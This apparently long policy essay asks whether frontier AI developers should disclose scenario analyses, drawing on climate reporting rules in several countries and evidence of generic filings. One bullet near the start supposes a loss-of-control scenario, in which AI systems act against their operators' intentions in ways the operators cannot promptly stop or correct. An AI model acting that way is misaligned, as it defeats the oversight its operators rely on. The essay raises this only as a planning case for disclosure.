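# Should frontier AI developers be required to disclose scenario analyses?

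## What scenario analysis is and what the climate rules require

Scenario analysis is a planning method in which a company describes several possible futures and works out what would happen in each to its business or to the people its business affects, without claiming that any of them will happen. Since 2017, investors and regulators have asked companies to do this for climate change and publish the results, and a growing number of countries now require it by law.

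Whether governments should put a similar duty on frontier AI developers is an open question. These are the few firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and laws define them by computing power and revenue. Some already publish risk reports, which explain how dangerous their current models are and why they judge the risk acceptable, and some laws now require similar reporting. A risk report need not cover what the developer would do if its next model turned out far stronger than its safeguards could handle, which is a practical worry because AI capabilities are rising fast. That would be covered in a scenario report, meaning a scenario analysis that a frontier developer publishes or gives to a regulator in confidence.

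Such a report could deal with three kinds of future:

- **Capability jump:** what AI models can do rises faster or further than the developer planned its safeguards for. The scenario would follow the decisions on security and release that the company then has to make.
- **Misuse:** people use a model to cause serious harm, for example with weapons or cyberattacks. The scenario would trace one such attack and the company's response to it.
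- **Loss of control:** AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot promptly stop or correct. The scenario would ask who notices, how soon, and what the company can still switch off.

The main doubt about requiring AI developers to disclose scenario analyses comes from climate reporting. Critics call much of that reporting boilerplate, meaning text so general that it would be equally true of another company or another year. AI companies could likewise meet the formal terms of a new requirement without doing or disclosing the analysis it was meant to produce. How easily companies can do this under the climate rules depends on how the rules are worded.

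### Scenarios, forecasts and tests

The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) was the first body to ask companies widely for climate scenarios. Its *Recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures* (2017) define scenario analysis as a process for identifying and assessing the implications of a range of plausible future states under uncertainty. The scenarios are "hypothetical constructs" and can consist of written narrative, numbers and models, or both.

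A forecast states what will probably happen, and events later show whether it was right. A scenario supposes that something happens and follows the consequences. New Zealand's Financial Markets Authority (FMA) enforces the country's climate reporting law. Its information sheet *Climate-related Disclosures* (2023) applies this distinction by telling companies to keep words like "may", "could" and "likely" out of their scenario narratives. A company cannot test its strategy against a flood that may or may not come, so the narrative has to state that the flood comes and what it damages.

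This means that events cannot prove a scenario wrong. A company that analyses a future in which the carbon price triples has not made a mistake if the price stays flat. The fair criticisms of a scenario are that it is implausible, internally inconsistent or not challenging enough. New Zealand's legal definition covers all three by requiring a "plausible, challenging" description built on consistent assumptions. Scenarios that are not challenging enough deserve the most attention in a disclosure regime, because a company that chooses its own scenarios has a reason to choose ones it would survive.

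The FMA also distinguishes exploratory scenarios, which start from the present and follow events forward, from normative ones, which start from a desired outcome and work back to the steps that would produce it. It expects companies to use exploratory scenarios. A plan to reach net zero emissions by 2050 is normative, and it does not show what would happen to the company if the rest of the world did not reach net zero by then.

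Scenario analysis is closely related to stress testing. In a typical bank stress test, a supervisor writes one severe scenario, every bank runs it, and the supervisor compares a resulting number, such as the capital a bank has left, with a minimum. Scenario analysis under the climate rules has no pass mark and need not produce a number. It is more like a stress test when a rule adopts a supervisor-set scenario, which a regulator or market authority writes and every reporting firm must analyse.

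Assessing a finished AI model also differs from scenario analysis. Testers can run the model and record what it does, whereas a scenario about a model that does not exist yet rests on reasoning and on what the company knows of its own plans. A developer could have excellent test results for its current model and no worked-out plan for the next one.

### Why investors asked for climate scenarios

The TCFD grew out of a worry about financial stability. The G20's finance ministers and central bank governors asked the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, to review how the financial sector could take account of climate change. The FSB set up the task force, chaired by Michael Bloomberg. Its 32 members came from banks, insurers, pension funds, large non-financial companies, accounting firms, credit rating agencies and other organizations,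 so people who would write the filings and people who would read them drafted the recommendations together.

The TCFD argued that investors who lack the right information about risk value assets wrongly and put capital in the wrong places. Climate risk is hard to price because the effects are large but their timing and severity are uncertain, and last year's accounts show little of them. The TCFD thought climate change mattered to decisions companies were already making, though many companies had dismissed it as a long-term issue. Nearly 200 countries had agreed in December 2015 to cut emissions, and a fast move away from fossil fuels could hurt some businesses in the near term. Scenarios help companies deal with this uncertainty because a company can estimate what a higher carbon price would cost it without knowing when the price will rise.

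The task force also expected scenario analysis to help the company doing it, by leading its managers to consider more possibilities and giving them indicators to watch. On this view, a filing that no investor reads could still do some good if the company did the thinking first, but one copied from a template helps neither investors nor the company.

The recommendations contain eleven disclosures under four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. The scenario item is the third under strategy, so practitioners call it "Strategy c". Under this item, a company should "describe the resilience of the organization's strategy", taking into account different climate-related scenarios, "including a 2°C or lower scenario". The part of a filing that does this is called the resilience disclosure. The accompanying guidance suggests that companies discuss where climate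 change may affect their strategies, how those strategies might change in response, and which scenarios and time horizons they considered.

A 2°C scenario lays out a path for energy use and emissions that would hold global warming to 2°C above the pre-industrial average. Many paths would do so, and the TCFD says in a footnote that it does not recommend any particular one. The recommendations were also voluntary, and they called for strategy disclosures in the annual financial filing only if the company deemed the information material, meaning important enough to matter to investors. In the industries most exposed to climate change, such as construction materials, the TCFD asked companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to consider publishing the information elsewhere even if they judged it immaterial.

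Governments quickly began to turn the voluntary scheme into law. According to the TCFD's *2023 Status Report* (2023), 19 jurisdictions with close to 60% of world GDP had final or proposed requirements in line with the recommendations. The FSB then disbanded the task force and passed its monitoring work to the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which had just written a fuller standard based on the same recommendations.

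### What IFRS S2 requires

The ISSB's *IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures* (2023) is binding only in countries that adopt it. Nearly 40 jurisdictions are adopting the ISSB's standards or working them into their own rules, according to figures from the IFRS Foundation, the ISSB's parent body, cited in the accounting network BDO's *30 June 2026 Sustainability Reporting Jurisdictional Update* (2026). Paragraph 22 of IFRS S2 contains the scenario analysis requirement, which has two parts.

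The first half concerns the result. A company must disclose its assessment of its own climate resilience in enough detail for investors to understand what the assessment implies for its strategy and how it would need to respond, which large uncertainties it considered, and how far it could adapt. On adaptation, the company must cover how much money it has available and how freely it can use that money, whether it could redeploy, repurpose, upgrade or close existing assets, and what difference its current and planned investments make.

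The second half concerns the working. The company must disclose:

- which scenarios it used, where they came from and why it thought them relevant;
- whether they covered a diverse range, and whether they dealt with physical risks (such as floods and heat) or transition risks (such as new carbon taxes);
- whether one of them was in line with the latest international climate agreement;
- the time horizons and the parts of the business it covered;
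- its main assumptions about climate policy, the wider economy, regional conditions, energy use and technology;
- the reporting period in which it did the analysis.

The ISSB requires much more explanation than the TCFD did, but it is less prescriptive on one point. In Strategy c, the TCFD told companies to include a scenario of 2°C or lower. IFRS S2 requires a company to disclose whether it used a scenario in line with the latest international climate agreement, and the company may answer "no".

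The standard requires a company to update its resilience assessment every year, but lets it wait to redo the underlying scenario analysis until it renews its strategic plan, for example every three to five years. In the years between, the company can leave its description of inputs and assumptions unchanged. This schedule is reasonable for a mine or a power station, but an AI rule that copied it would let a developer report for years on scenarios written before several generations of its own models.

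The scope of IFRS S2 would also suit AI poorly. The standard serves investors, lenders and other creditors, and it covers only risks that could reasonably be expected to affect a company's cash flows, access to finance or cost of capital. A direct copy for AI would therefore cover harm to the public only to the extent that it could hurt the developer financially, through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation.

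### Where the standard leaves room

Three features of IFRS S2 leave a good deal to the company's judgement. The first is that a company's approach to scenario analysis must be "commensurate with the entity's circumstances", meaning its exposure to climate risk and its skills, capabilities and resources. The IFRS Foundation's *Climate resilience and climate-related scenario analysis requirements in IFRS S2* (2026), a set of training slides, describes two invented firms that both comply. A large energy company with high exposure and experienced staff runs four scenarios through quantitative models. A mid-sized maker of consumer goods, moderately exposed and new to the method, uses three scenarios and written narrative only.

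The clause gives companies less leeway than it may seem to. A company with high exposure and the necessary skills or resources must use a more advanced, quantitative approach. One with high exposure but no skills may start with a narrative approach but must develop it further, and the application guidance adds that a company with resources available can invest in the skills it lacks. Frontier developers would find it hard to claim inexperience under a similar rule, since nobody is more exposed to the risks of frontier AI or knows more about it.

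The standard also limits the effort required of a company, which must consider all reasonable and supportable information available to it "without undue cost or effort". The standard doesn't quantify "undue", but it counts published scenarios from authoritative sources as available without undue cost, so a company cannot claim that it had none to work with. Scientific and official bodies have published many such scenarios for climate. AI has no comparable set with the same standing, so a developer under the same clause would have to write more of its own.

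Finally, the company picks the scenarios. The IFRS Foundation states that the standard "does not prescribe the scenarios to use", though a company needs a reasonable basis for its choice and the scenarios must be relevant to its activities and locations. There is a good case for this freedom, because a coastal insurer and an inland steelmaker face different dangers, and investors might learn little about either from one fixed scenario. But it also makes companies harder to compare. When two steelmakers choose different scenarios, an investor cannot tell whether the better result reflects a stronger company or a milder scenario.

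### Countries that fix more

Australia and New Zealand each limit that choice. Australian companies follow a local version of IFRS S2, but the Corporations Act also requires them to use at least two scenarios. One must assume warming of 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels and the other warming "well exceeding 2°C", according to *What should your sustainability report contain?*, a guide from ASIC, the Australian securities regulator. Boshoff and Amos, in *How to align scenario analysis to assess climate resilience with Corporations Act*, put the second at 2.5°C or higher. Directors must also declare that, in their opinion, the report complies with the law. For financial years that begin between 2025 and 2027, they need only declare that the company took reasonable steps to ensure that it does.

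New Zealand requires companies to analyze three scenarios, one at 1.5°C, one at 3°C or more, and a third that the company chooses. But it requires less disclosure about the outcome. Companies must describe the process they followed, but they don't have to disclose how resilient their business turned out to be. A company that merely discloses that it did no analysis breaks the rule, and the FMA, the regulator, inspects the underlying records to check that the analysis was done. The regulator may therefore see results that investors don't.

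| Rule | Scenarios required | What the company publishes about the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| TCFD Strategy c (voluntary) | Different scenarios, one at 2°C or lower | The resilience of its strategy |
| IFRS S2 | The company's choice, with reasons | Its resilience assessment, updated yearly |
| Australia | At least two: 1.5°C, and well above 2°C | Its resilience under those scenarios |
| New Zealand | At least three: 1.5°C, 3°C or more, and one other | The process; the result is optional |

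Two Australian companies can both analyse a 1.5°C outcome and assume very different carbon prices because, as IFRS S2 notes, several carbon price paths can lead to that outcome. New Zealand's standard setter has proposed a new standard based on IFRS S2 and harmonised with Australia's rules. BDO reports that the new standard would be optional from 2028 and mandatory from 2033.

In the United States, by contrast, federal climate disclosure rules never took effect (Cleary Gottlieb, *SEC Proposes to Rescind Its Climate Disclosure Rules*, 2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, adopted the rules in March 2024, and they would have applied to nearly every public company. The SEC suspended them in April 2024 while opponents challenged them in court, stopped defending them in March 2025, and proposed to rescind them on 29 May 2026. The SEC (2026) called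 the rules "overly burdensome and costly" and argued that disclosure duties should stay within its legal authority and concern only what is material to investors.

Comments on the proposal closed on 3 August 2026. *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures* (Chemnick, 2026) reports that public pension managers objected in their comments, telling the SEC that the disclosures contain valuable information that is not always available elsewhere. Repeal would leave companies with the SEC's 2010 guidance, which calls for climate information where it is material. California has its own climate-risk law, but a court has halted enforcement during an appeal.

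### A cement maker's filing

A hypothetical cement maker emits 1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and pays a carbon price of $50 a tonne, so its annual bill is $50 million. In its scenario, the carbon price rises to $150 a tonne, which adds $100 million to the bill. If the company can pass 60% of the increase on to customers by raising its own prices, it recovers $60 million and ends up $40 million a year worse off. This assumes that its cement sales and emissions don't change.

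A useful filing would print something like this:

> At a carbon price of $150 a tonne instead of $50, our costs rise by $100 million a year. We assume customers pay 60% of the increase, which leaves us $40 million a year worse off.

The boilerplate version would run:

> We have considered a range of climate scenarios, including higher carbon prices. We believe our strategy is resilient, although future policy changes could affect our costs.

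A reader can argue with the first passage. An analyst who expects cheap imports to limit the customers' share to 30% can redo the calculation and get $70 million. A lender can compare either figure with the company's profits, and next year both can check whether the company still assumes 60%. Readers can't do any of this with the second passage, because it is so general that companies in unrelated industries could publish it unchanged.

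The example is easy because companies all measure carbon dioxide in tonnes, and a carbon price converts those tonnes into a cost in their accounts. A sudden jump in AI capability has no such price. To be useful, a statement from an AI developer would more often have to name an event, a deadline and an action, and outsiders would need a way to check that the company could carry out the action.

The boilerplate passage would not satisfy IFRS S2 on its own, since it names no scenario, source, horizon or assumption. The company could add all of those and still leave out the $40 million. The standard requires a cement maker with high exposure and ample resources to do the quantitative analysis, but is less explicit about whether it must publish the result. Paragraph 22 provides only that a company giving quantitative information may disclose "a single amount or a range". The filing must also meet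 the general test that investors can understand the company's resilience, and an auditor or regulator would have to judge whether it does so without the figure.

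## What companies disclosed under the climate rules

Critics who call climate filings boilerplate are often describing several different failures. Some companies publish no scenario analysis, and others publish one so general that it would fit almost any company. A company can also publish a detailed, specific analysis and then ignore it when preparing its accounts. Each failure needs its own remedy. A clear legal duty may be enough to get companies to publish an analysis, but it won't make a vague analysis specific or ensure that a company uses a specific one in its decisions.

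While reporting was largely voluntary, by far the most common failure was that companies published no scenario analysis. After the UK, New Zealand and Australia made reporting a legal duty, most of the large companies that regulators examined published something, and a main complaint became that the text was generic. There is much less evidence on whether companies linked their scenario analyses to their financial accounts, and most of it concerns climate reporting in general.

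### Companies that published no analysis

The best-known counts come from the TCFD, which for its last review used software to search more than 19,000 reports from 1,365 large companies for text that appeared to match its eleven recommended disclosures. The resilience disclosure was the rarest in every year. Only 4% of companies made it for fiscal year 2020, 9% for 2021 and 11% for 2022. For 2022, 64% described how their board oversaw climate matters and 71% gave the metrics they used. Companies seem to find it easier to describe who is in charge or report what they already measure than to work out how climate scenarios would affect them. In an earlier survey of more than 200 companies, nearly 90% called the resilience disclosure somewhat or very difficult.

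| Companies reviewed, fiscal year 2022 | Share making the resilience disclosure |
|---|---|
| All 1,365 | 11% |
| Europe | 24% |
| Asia Pacific | 11% |
| North America | 6% |
| Market value above $12.3 billion | 16% |
| Market value below $3.2 billion | 5% |
| Energy | 16% |
| Technology and media | 5% |

The TCFD also ran the software on a wider group of about 3,100 companies of all sizes. In this group, 16% of European companies and 3% of North American companies made the disclosure. Every region except Europe had at least one industry in which no company made it.

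These figures measure whether a disclosure was present. The TCFD said it did not design the review to assess quality, so a vague passage could count towards the 11% if it appeared to match. The software could read only English, and it ignored materiality, so a company with good reason to think climate change unimportant to its business still counted as not disclosing. Many of the companies also had no legal duty to report. The figures therefore show that most companies left the analysis out, but not how many of the rest wrote boilerplate. The TCFD's 2022 report can't be used to extend the series backwards, because the TCFD used different software for it and warned against comparing the results.

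The IFRS Foundation took over the monitoring and found similar results. In *Progress on Corporate Climate-related Disclosures* (2024), it reported that 82% of 3,814 public companies made at least one of the eleven disclosures for fiscal year 2023, but only 2–3% made all of them. The Foundation warned that few companies gave investors the full set of information, especially about the effect of climate change on their businesses, strategies and financial planning.

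Evidence from the UK shows more clearly what a legal duty changes, because a regulator there compared the same companies before and after the duty took effect. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial markets regulator, required companies with a premium listing in London to state whether they had made the TCFD disclosures and, if they had not, to explain why. The first reports under this rule came out in early 2022. The FCA gave companies some latitude on scenario analysis, which was not among the seven disclosures it ordinarily expected from every company.

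In the FCA's *Review of TCFD-aligned disclosures by premium listed commercial companies* (2022), 130 of 171 companies (76%) said they had made the resilience disclosure. The FCA then read the reports of 31 of them closely. About two-thirds gave the outcome of at least a qualitative scenario analysis (one in words, without figures), up from less than a third the year before.

Some of that rise would probably have happened without the rule. The TCFD's worldwide figure also roughly doubled over the same period, from 4% to 9%, and most of the companies in that review were outside the UK. The FCA had no comparison group of similar companies outside its rule. Still, a rise from under a third to about two-thirds in one year is large, especially for an item that companies could omit if they explained why. Those that omitted it were typically the smallest, and most of them promised an analysis within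 two years.

The difference between the UK's 76% and the TCFD's 24% for Europe can't be credited to the law, because the two figures cover different companies and years and were produced differently. The UK figure is based on what companies said about themselves, while the TCFD figure comes from software that applied the same test to every report.

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK regulator for accounting and auditing, examined 25 premium-listed companies, in a sample weighted towards large companies with high exposure to climate change. The FRC's *TCFD disclosures and climate in the financial statements* (2022) found that 22 of the 25 described how their strategy would fare under different scenarios. The other three said they had not complied and stated when they expected to.

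Smaller companies did worse under a stricter law. The UK's Companies Act requires large private companies and companies on AIM, London's market for smaller firms, to publish an analysis of their resilience. They may leave it out only if they explain why readers don't need it to understand the business. The FRC's *Climate-related Financial Disclosures by AIM and Large Private Companies*, published in January 2025, covered 20 of these companies, most of which were preparing such disclosures for the first time. None used the exemption, yet several gave no analysis. One explained that scenario information was not readily available from outside sources, but the FRC pointed out that other companies had found and used it.

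Frontier AI developers resemble the 25 large, exposed companies more than these 20. A clear duty would therefore probably lead every developer to disclose a document, but ensuring that the document had substance would be harder.

### Analyses that could belong to any company

The FCA found that some UK companies claiming to have made the required disclosures had written text that was "very limited in content". In its sample of 25, the FRC consistently rated compliance lower than the companies did.

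The FRC found that companies generally named their scenarios but disclosed less about why they had chosen them, what they had assumed and how they had done the analysis. Readers need these details to test a scenario. Of the 25 companies, 22 used a scenario of 2°C or lower and 21 used a "hothouse" scenario, in which warming continues and physical damage grows. Twenty-two companies described their resilience, but only seven of them quantified it. Seventeen indicated that scenarios informed their strategy and financial planning, but it was often unclear how.

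In the FRC's examples of generic text, some companies named "changing weather patterns" as a risk without saying which operations the weather threatened. In weaker filings, companies claimed that a diversified portfolio protected them, without showing that sites in one place could make up for losses in another. The claim may well be true of some companies, but a reader can't tell which, because a company with no such protection could make the same claim.

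The 20 smaller companies had the same problem, but worse. The FRC found that their analyses, where they gave any, often lacked the details about the company or the scenario that a reader would need to judge resilience. Almost all of the analysis was qualitative, which the law permits. A minority had copied climate information from their parent company without adapting it, and one disclosed the parent's performance indicators as its own. Climate disclosures still took up, on average, about a quarter of the strategic report, the part of the annual report in which directors explain the business and its risks.

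A filing can contain weak reasoning even when a regulator holds it up as an example. The FRC praised Impellam, a staffing company, for describing three scenarios and setting out the potential effect of each risk under each one. Impellam concluded that it faced no material climate risk in the short to medium term, which is plausible for a company that supplies workers. It then reasoned that its own net zero strategy could mitigate the longer-term risks. Cutting its emissions could protect Impellam from a carbon tax or from clients who demand clean suppliers, but it would do almost nothing about heat or floods, which depend on global emissions. Because Impellam wrote down its argument, readers can find this weak step, which they would not have seen in a vaguer filing.

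New Zealand's rules on scenarios were more detailed, but many companies still left out the narrative. In 2024 the FMA reviewed 70 climate statements from the first year of mandatory reporting and found room for improvement in almost all of them, though it judged that overall they met its expectations. Some had no scenario narrative, or one of only a sentence or two. Others described a future world without explaining how it came about. Some explained at length how the company had built its scenarios but said little about how its own business fared in them. That analysis is the purpose of the exercise and the hardest part to copy from somebody else.

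The FMA also suspected that some companies had ranked their scenarios wrongly, treating the 1.5°C scenario as low risk, the 3°C scenario as high risk and the third as in between. That order makes sense for floods and heat, but holding warming to 1.5°C requires very rapid emissions cuts, which can mean high carbon prices and sudden bans that hurt a company badly. A company that treats this scenario as mild skips one of its hardest tests while appearing to comply with the rule. An AI developer could make the same mistake by assuming that a scenario with slow capability growth must be safe and not considering what misuse would look like in it.

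In 2025 the FMA reviewed 39 more first-year statements and drew broadly the same conclusions. A new finding was that some companies had identified physical risks using only the average result of several climate models. If some models project more rain and others less, the average may be slightly more rain. A company relying on that average would miss the risk of drought, and its filing could give precise figures while omitting the most damaging outcome.

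The FMA could not tell a company that had done no analysis from one that had done a good analysis and described it badly. The law requires companies to keep records of their work, but the FMA did not request any for its 2024 or 2025 reports. It stated that it could not comment on whether the statements reflected what companies did. It planned to check records where it found significant problems, starting in the third year of reporting, and to sample them routinely for financial years starting in 2026. Until a regulator checks records, a filing with little detail is only weak evidence that the company did little analysis.

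Academic studies of generic disclosures began with voluntary reports. In *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking* (2022), Bingler, Kraus and colleagues trained a language model, ClimateBert, to recognise which TCFD topic a passage covered, and applied it to the reports of companies that had publicly supported the TCFD. They concluded that this support was mostly cheap talk and that the companies reported mainly the less material climate information. This is good evidence that a public promise to disclose does not produce useful disclosure. It is weaker evidence against a legal duty to disclose, which Bingler and colleagues recommended as the remedy. Sorting passages by topic also doesn't show whether a scenario was severe enough.

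### The best filings

Some companies did publish analyses that a reader could examine and dispute. In its 2022 review, the FRC highlighted BP, the oil company, for disclosing its assumptions for each scenario and each part of its business. An analyst who disagrees about, say, future oil demand can see which assumption to change and which part of the company it affects. The FRC also highlighted Unilever, which makes food and household goods, for quantifying how carbon costs could affect it over several time periods. The insurer Prudential used scenario analysis to show how physical risks differed between the areas where it operates.

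Some early filings based on the ISSB standards go further. *First movers on IFRS S1 and S2*, a review by the consultancy Black Sun Global, describes how the Singaporean bank OCBC used the location of each asset to identify the hazards it faces, then estimated the financial impact. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated how far the value of its collateral, the property that borrowers pledge against their loans, could move under severe physical risk, and connected this to possible credit risk. In such a scenario, a flood lowers the value of a building, which can leave the bank with less to recover if the borrower defaults, and an outsider can question each of these steps.

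A small filer can also make specific disclosures. The FRC praised the parent company of WSH, a private UK group, for putting the potential financial effect of its scenarios in a table and describing the scenarios elsewhere in its annual accounts. More generally, the FRC found that better disclosures were shorter and often used tables or diagrams.

These examples show that the rules leave room for informative filings, but the examples are limited as evidence. The FRC did not verify the information behind the filings it praised, and a consultancy that advises companies on reporting has reasons to show the method at its best. Several of the companies also already had relevant knowledge. Banks know where their collateral is, and BP has long experience of estimating how prices affect its business. AI developers have similar knowledge about some matters, such as how long it takes to withdraw a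 model, but very little about others, such as how much damage a new kind of cyberattack would cause.

### Analyses that the accounts do not reflect

A company's accounts contain assumptions about the future, which makes them a useful check on its scenarios. Suppose a company expects to use a $400 million plant for another 20 years and spreads the cost evenly, recording an expense of $20 million a year. In its climate filing, it describes a scenario in which new laws close the plant after ten years. If the company expected that closure, it would have to spread the cost over ten years, and the annual expense would double to $40 million.

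The company need not change its accounts just because of the scenario, since a scenario describes a possible future without predicting it. The company may have good reasons to expect to use the plant for the full 20 years. It is at fault if it doesn't tell readers whether it has considered the difference between the scenario and the accounts, or if it announces a plan to close the plant while the accounts still assume 20 years of use.

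The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) reported in its 2022 review that some companies had said they intended to replace certain assets, or had set net zero targets, without explaining how they had considered climate change when estimating the assets' useful lives. In a later review of smaller companies, the FRC could not tell whether one company's plan to retire energy-inefficient assets had affected its accounts.

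The gap seems to have been common at the start. The *Climate roundtable report* from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) looked at 26 companies that named climate change as a principal risk in their 2021 annual reports. Twelve of them did not mention climate in their financial statements. In the FRC's sample of larger, more exposed companies, 22 of 25 referred to climate risk in their financial statements, though some did so in generic terms. Neither count isolates scenario analysis. A company could mention climate in its accounts but ignore its scenarios, or have sound reasons for not mentioning climate.

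In New Zealand, some companies reported climate effects in their financial statements but left them out of their climate statements. The FMA found that one had written down the value of part of its business because of a climate-related event, and another had disclosed possible climate-related liabilities. These were only a few cases among 70, but they are harder to excuse than a missing forecast because the companies had already published the information elsewhere.

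Companies can close the gap by adding a calculation to their accounts that shows how the reported figures would change under the assumptions in their climate scenarios, as the FRC found some had done. The main accounts still use the company's own best estimate, and readers can see how much the figures depend on it. In the plant example, the company would disclose in a note that closure after ten years would add $20 million to annual costs.

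Readers of a frontier AI developer's financial accounts would often be unable to tell whether a scenario analysis had affected its decisions. A scenario in which a model's capabilities advance faster than its safeguards should change security staffing, computing budgets and release dates before it changes the value of any asset. Checking for those changes would mean comparing the scenario report with internal plans, which a regulator could see more easily than an investor could.

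### What improved with time, feedback and assurance

The clearest improvement was in the UK, where the share of the FCA's 31 companies disclosing the outcome of a scenario analysis roughly doubled in the first year of the rule. Later progress is harder to establish. The trade publication IPE reported that the FRC, in a 2023 review of 20 companies, found an "incremental improvement" in how they disclosed net zero commitments, a subject related to scenario analysis but distinct from it. Asset managers in the same review still failed to state how climate change would affect their profits.

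New Zealand provides a more direct test of whether feedback improves disclosures. The FMA published its first findings in December 2024 and wrote to some companies individually. The same weaknesses appeared again in 2025, but this proves little because many of the 39 statements in that review were for financial years that had ended before the first findings were published. The FMA's *2026 Climate-related Disclosures Insights Report* (2026) is a better test because it covers 62 statements from companies' second year of reporting. The FMA found clearer structures, better emissions figures and better explanations of governance and risk management, but did not list scenario analysis among the main improvements.

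Some second-year filings also had a new weakness in that they referred readers to the previous year's statement for information they needed, such as the description of the scenario analysis. The FMA told companies that this made the current statement less complete and less useful. It also asked them to replace phrases like "severe weather events" with the specific hazard and the assets it threatened. Companies had thus improved their descriptions of their organisation faster than their descriptions of what might happen to it, a pattern the TCFD also found worldwide.

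The FMA chose to educate companies before punishing them, and it expects to keep this approach to the data behind their physical risk disclosures until at least 2030. Later results may be hard to compare with these because, as of July 2026, the government planned to remove fund managers from the regime and raise the size threshold for listed companies. Any later improvement could simply mean that weaker reporters had left.

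Australia started with a detailed standard, outside assurance and a directors' declaration. By early May 2026, companies had lodged 259 reports for the year ending December 2025, 34 of them from listed entities, according to ESG Post's *ASIC signals stricter oversight as first corporate sustainability reports roll in* (2026). Most large Australian companies have financial years that end in June, so this was an early and fairly small group.

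The Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) interviewed directors and advisers from these first reporters. Auditors gave all the listed companies clean opinions at the level called limited assurance, which involves less checking than a full audit. The law extends assurance to more of the report over several years, so a clean opinion in the first year does not cover everything in it. The auditors still probably affected how companies worked. They interviewed staff, walked through processes and read committee minutes, and directors learned to document their reasoning early. One director recommended treating the report with the same discipline as a prospectus, the legal document a company issues when it sells shares.

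Companies still struggled to quantify financial effects despite assurance. AICD found that they had particular difficulty with estimates five to ten years ahead, and some relied heavily on the allowances in the standard, often citing high uncertainty. Advisers warned that companies were presenting results from hypothetical scenarios as if they were the effects management expected. This could create legal trouble if the published figures differ from those in the company's budgets. One director described starting with 20 scenarios and cutting them to two because the larger set had not helped the board decide anything.

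The Australian regulator, ASIC (2026), published early observations in May. According to AICD, ASIC found that the reports were better and more consistent than the earlier voluntary ones. It also asked for clearer disclosure of judgements and assumptions. Vucago (2026), in *ASIC flags disclosure flaws in first wave of mandatory climate reports*, adds that ASIC was concerned about misleading disclaimers and inconsistent descriptions of climate risk. ASIC's comparison supports the case for mandatory reporting, but it can't separate the effect of the standard from the effects of auditors and directors' fear of liability, because all three arrived together. ASIC planned to publish its final observations in the second half of 2026.

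## Why scenario disclosures become generic

Regulators in the UK, New Zealand and Australia have all had to ask companies for more detail about assumptions or about what could go wrong. The three countries have different reporting rules, so the problem probably has causes beyond the wording of any one country's rules. Companies often benefit from writing in general terms, and several features of scenario disclosure increase that benefit.

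### Companies choose their own scenarios

A company that picks a mild scenario can report a good result without stating anything false. The legal scholars Armour, Enriques and Wetzer (2021), who favour mandatory disclosure, warn in *Mandatory Corporate Climate Disclosures* that companies may design scenarios to give an "artificially rosy" picture of their prospects. A mild scenario also makes the disclosure vague, because the company has little damage to describe and no response to explain.

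Oil spill planning provides unusually clear evidence because a real accident later tested one plan. Alyeska, the consortium that ran the Alaska pipeline, had a 248-page contingency plan for spills in Prince William Sound when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground there in March 1989. The sociologist Lee Clarke, who interviewed officials that summer, reports in *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* that state regulators had insisted on a scenario for a 200,000-barrel spill. Alyeska gave it two pages in the plan, which the regulators approved. The scenario kept the calm seas and good visibility of Alyeska's 4,000-barrel scenario and lowered the wind from 8 knots to 5. In it, every agency cooperated, communications never failed, and only 5% of the oil remained in the environment.

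The tanker lost 260,000 barrels, close to the size of spill the regulators had asked Alyeska to plan for. But they had let Alyeska choose all the other conditions that would make a spill hard to handle. Alyeska had planned to have floating barriers and skimmers on site within five hours, but nobody put barriers around the ship for at least 35 hours. By the third day, winds of 70 miles per hour had stopped the work.

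### Events do not prove a scenario wrong

Scenario writers can't earn a reputation for accuracy the way forecasters can. Armour and colleagues consider whether independent "climate risk assessors" could solve the problem and conclude that investors couldn't tell good assessors from bad ones. The assessors would mostly model rare events without agreed methods, and decades could pass before anyone could compare their predictions with results. Economists call such a service a credence good, meaning that buyers can't judge its quality even after paying for it. The company would also pay the assessor and benefit from a low estimate of its risk, a conflict of interest familiar from credit ratings. In such a market, careful work costs more than generic work but earns little extra trust.

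Claims about the future are more prone to becoming generic than claims about what a company can do now. On the day of the Exxon Valdez accident, for example, responders had 4,000 gallons of dispersant, a chemical that breaks up oil, and needed nearly 500,000. An inspector could have counted the stock before the accident.

### Specific statements create legal and commercial risk

A company that publishes a figure gives opponents something to compare with its internal documents. New York State sued ExxonMobil over differences between the carbon costs the company described to investors and those it used in its own planning. ExxonMobil won in 2019 because, as Armour and colleagues note, the state had not shown that the alleged misstatement was material. But it still had to defend itself at trial. A company that had published only general remarks about carbon costs would probably have avoided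 a trial.

US law also gives companies some reason to be specific. It protects them from many private lawsuits over forward-looking statements if they include "meaningful cautionary statements", and courts have refused to treat pure boilerplate as meaningful. But lawyers can respond by adding more warnings, which lengthens a filing without necessarily making any of them more informative.

The commercial risk is that competitors will use what a company discloses. Armour and colleagues add that managers may prefer to stay quiet if the market is underestimating their company's climate risk. Some of the benefit of disclosure also goes to others, since details about one steelmaker help investors value its rivals. Companies therefore disclose too little when disclosure is voluntary, which is a standard argument for making it compulsory. Even then, a company still bears the risk of each specific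 statement it makes.

### Consultants and shared models

A company without its own climate modellers has to buy the analysis. Trust, Joshi and colleagues (2023) found that financial firms relied largely on outside model providers and that many did not fully understand the models' limits. Their report, *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios*, from the UK's professional body for actuaries and the University of Exeter, describes a supporting industry worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A provider can spread its costs by selling one method to many clients, who then have similar things to disclose. A client that doesn't understand the method can do little more than repeat the provider's description.

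Disclosures that rely on the same model can also repeat its errors. Modellers estimate the economic cost of warming with a damage function, an equation that converts a rise in temperature into lost output. Trust and colleagues found that commonly used functions largely exclude sea-level rise, mass migration and tipping points, beyond which changes such as the loss of an ice sheet become irreversible. Some economists using such methods estimate that 3°C of warming would reduce world output by about 2%.

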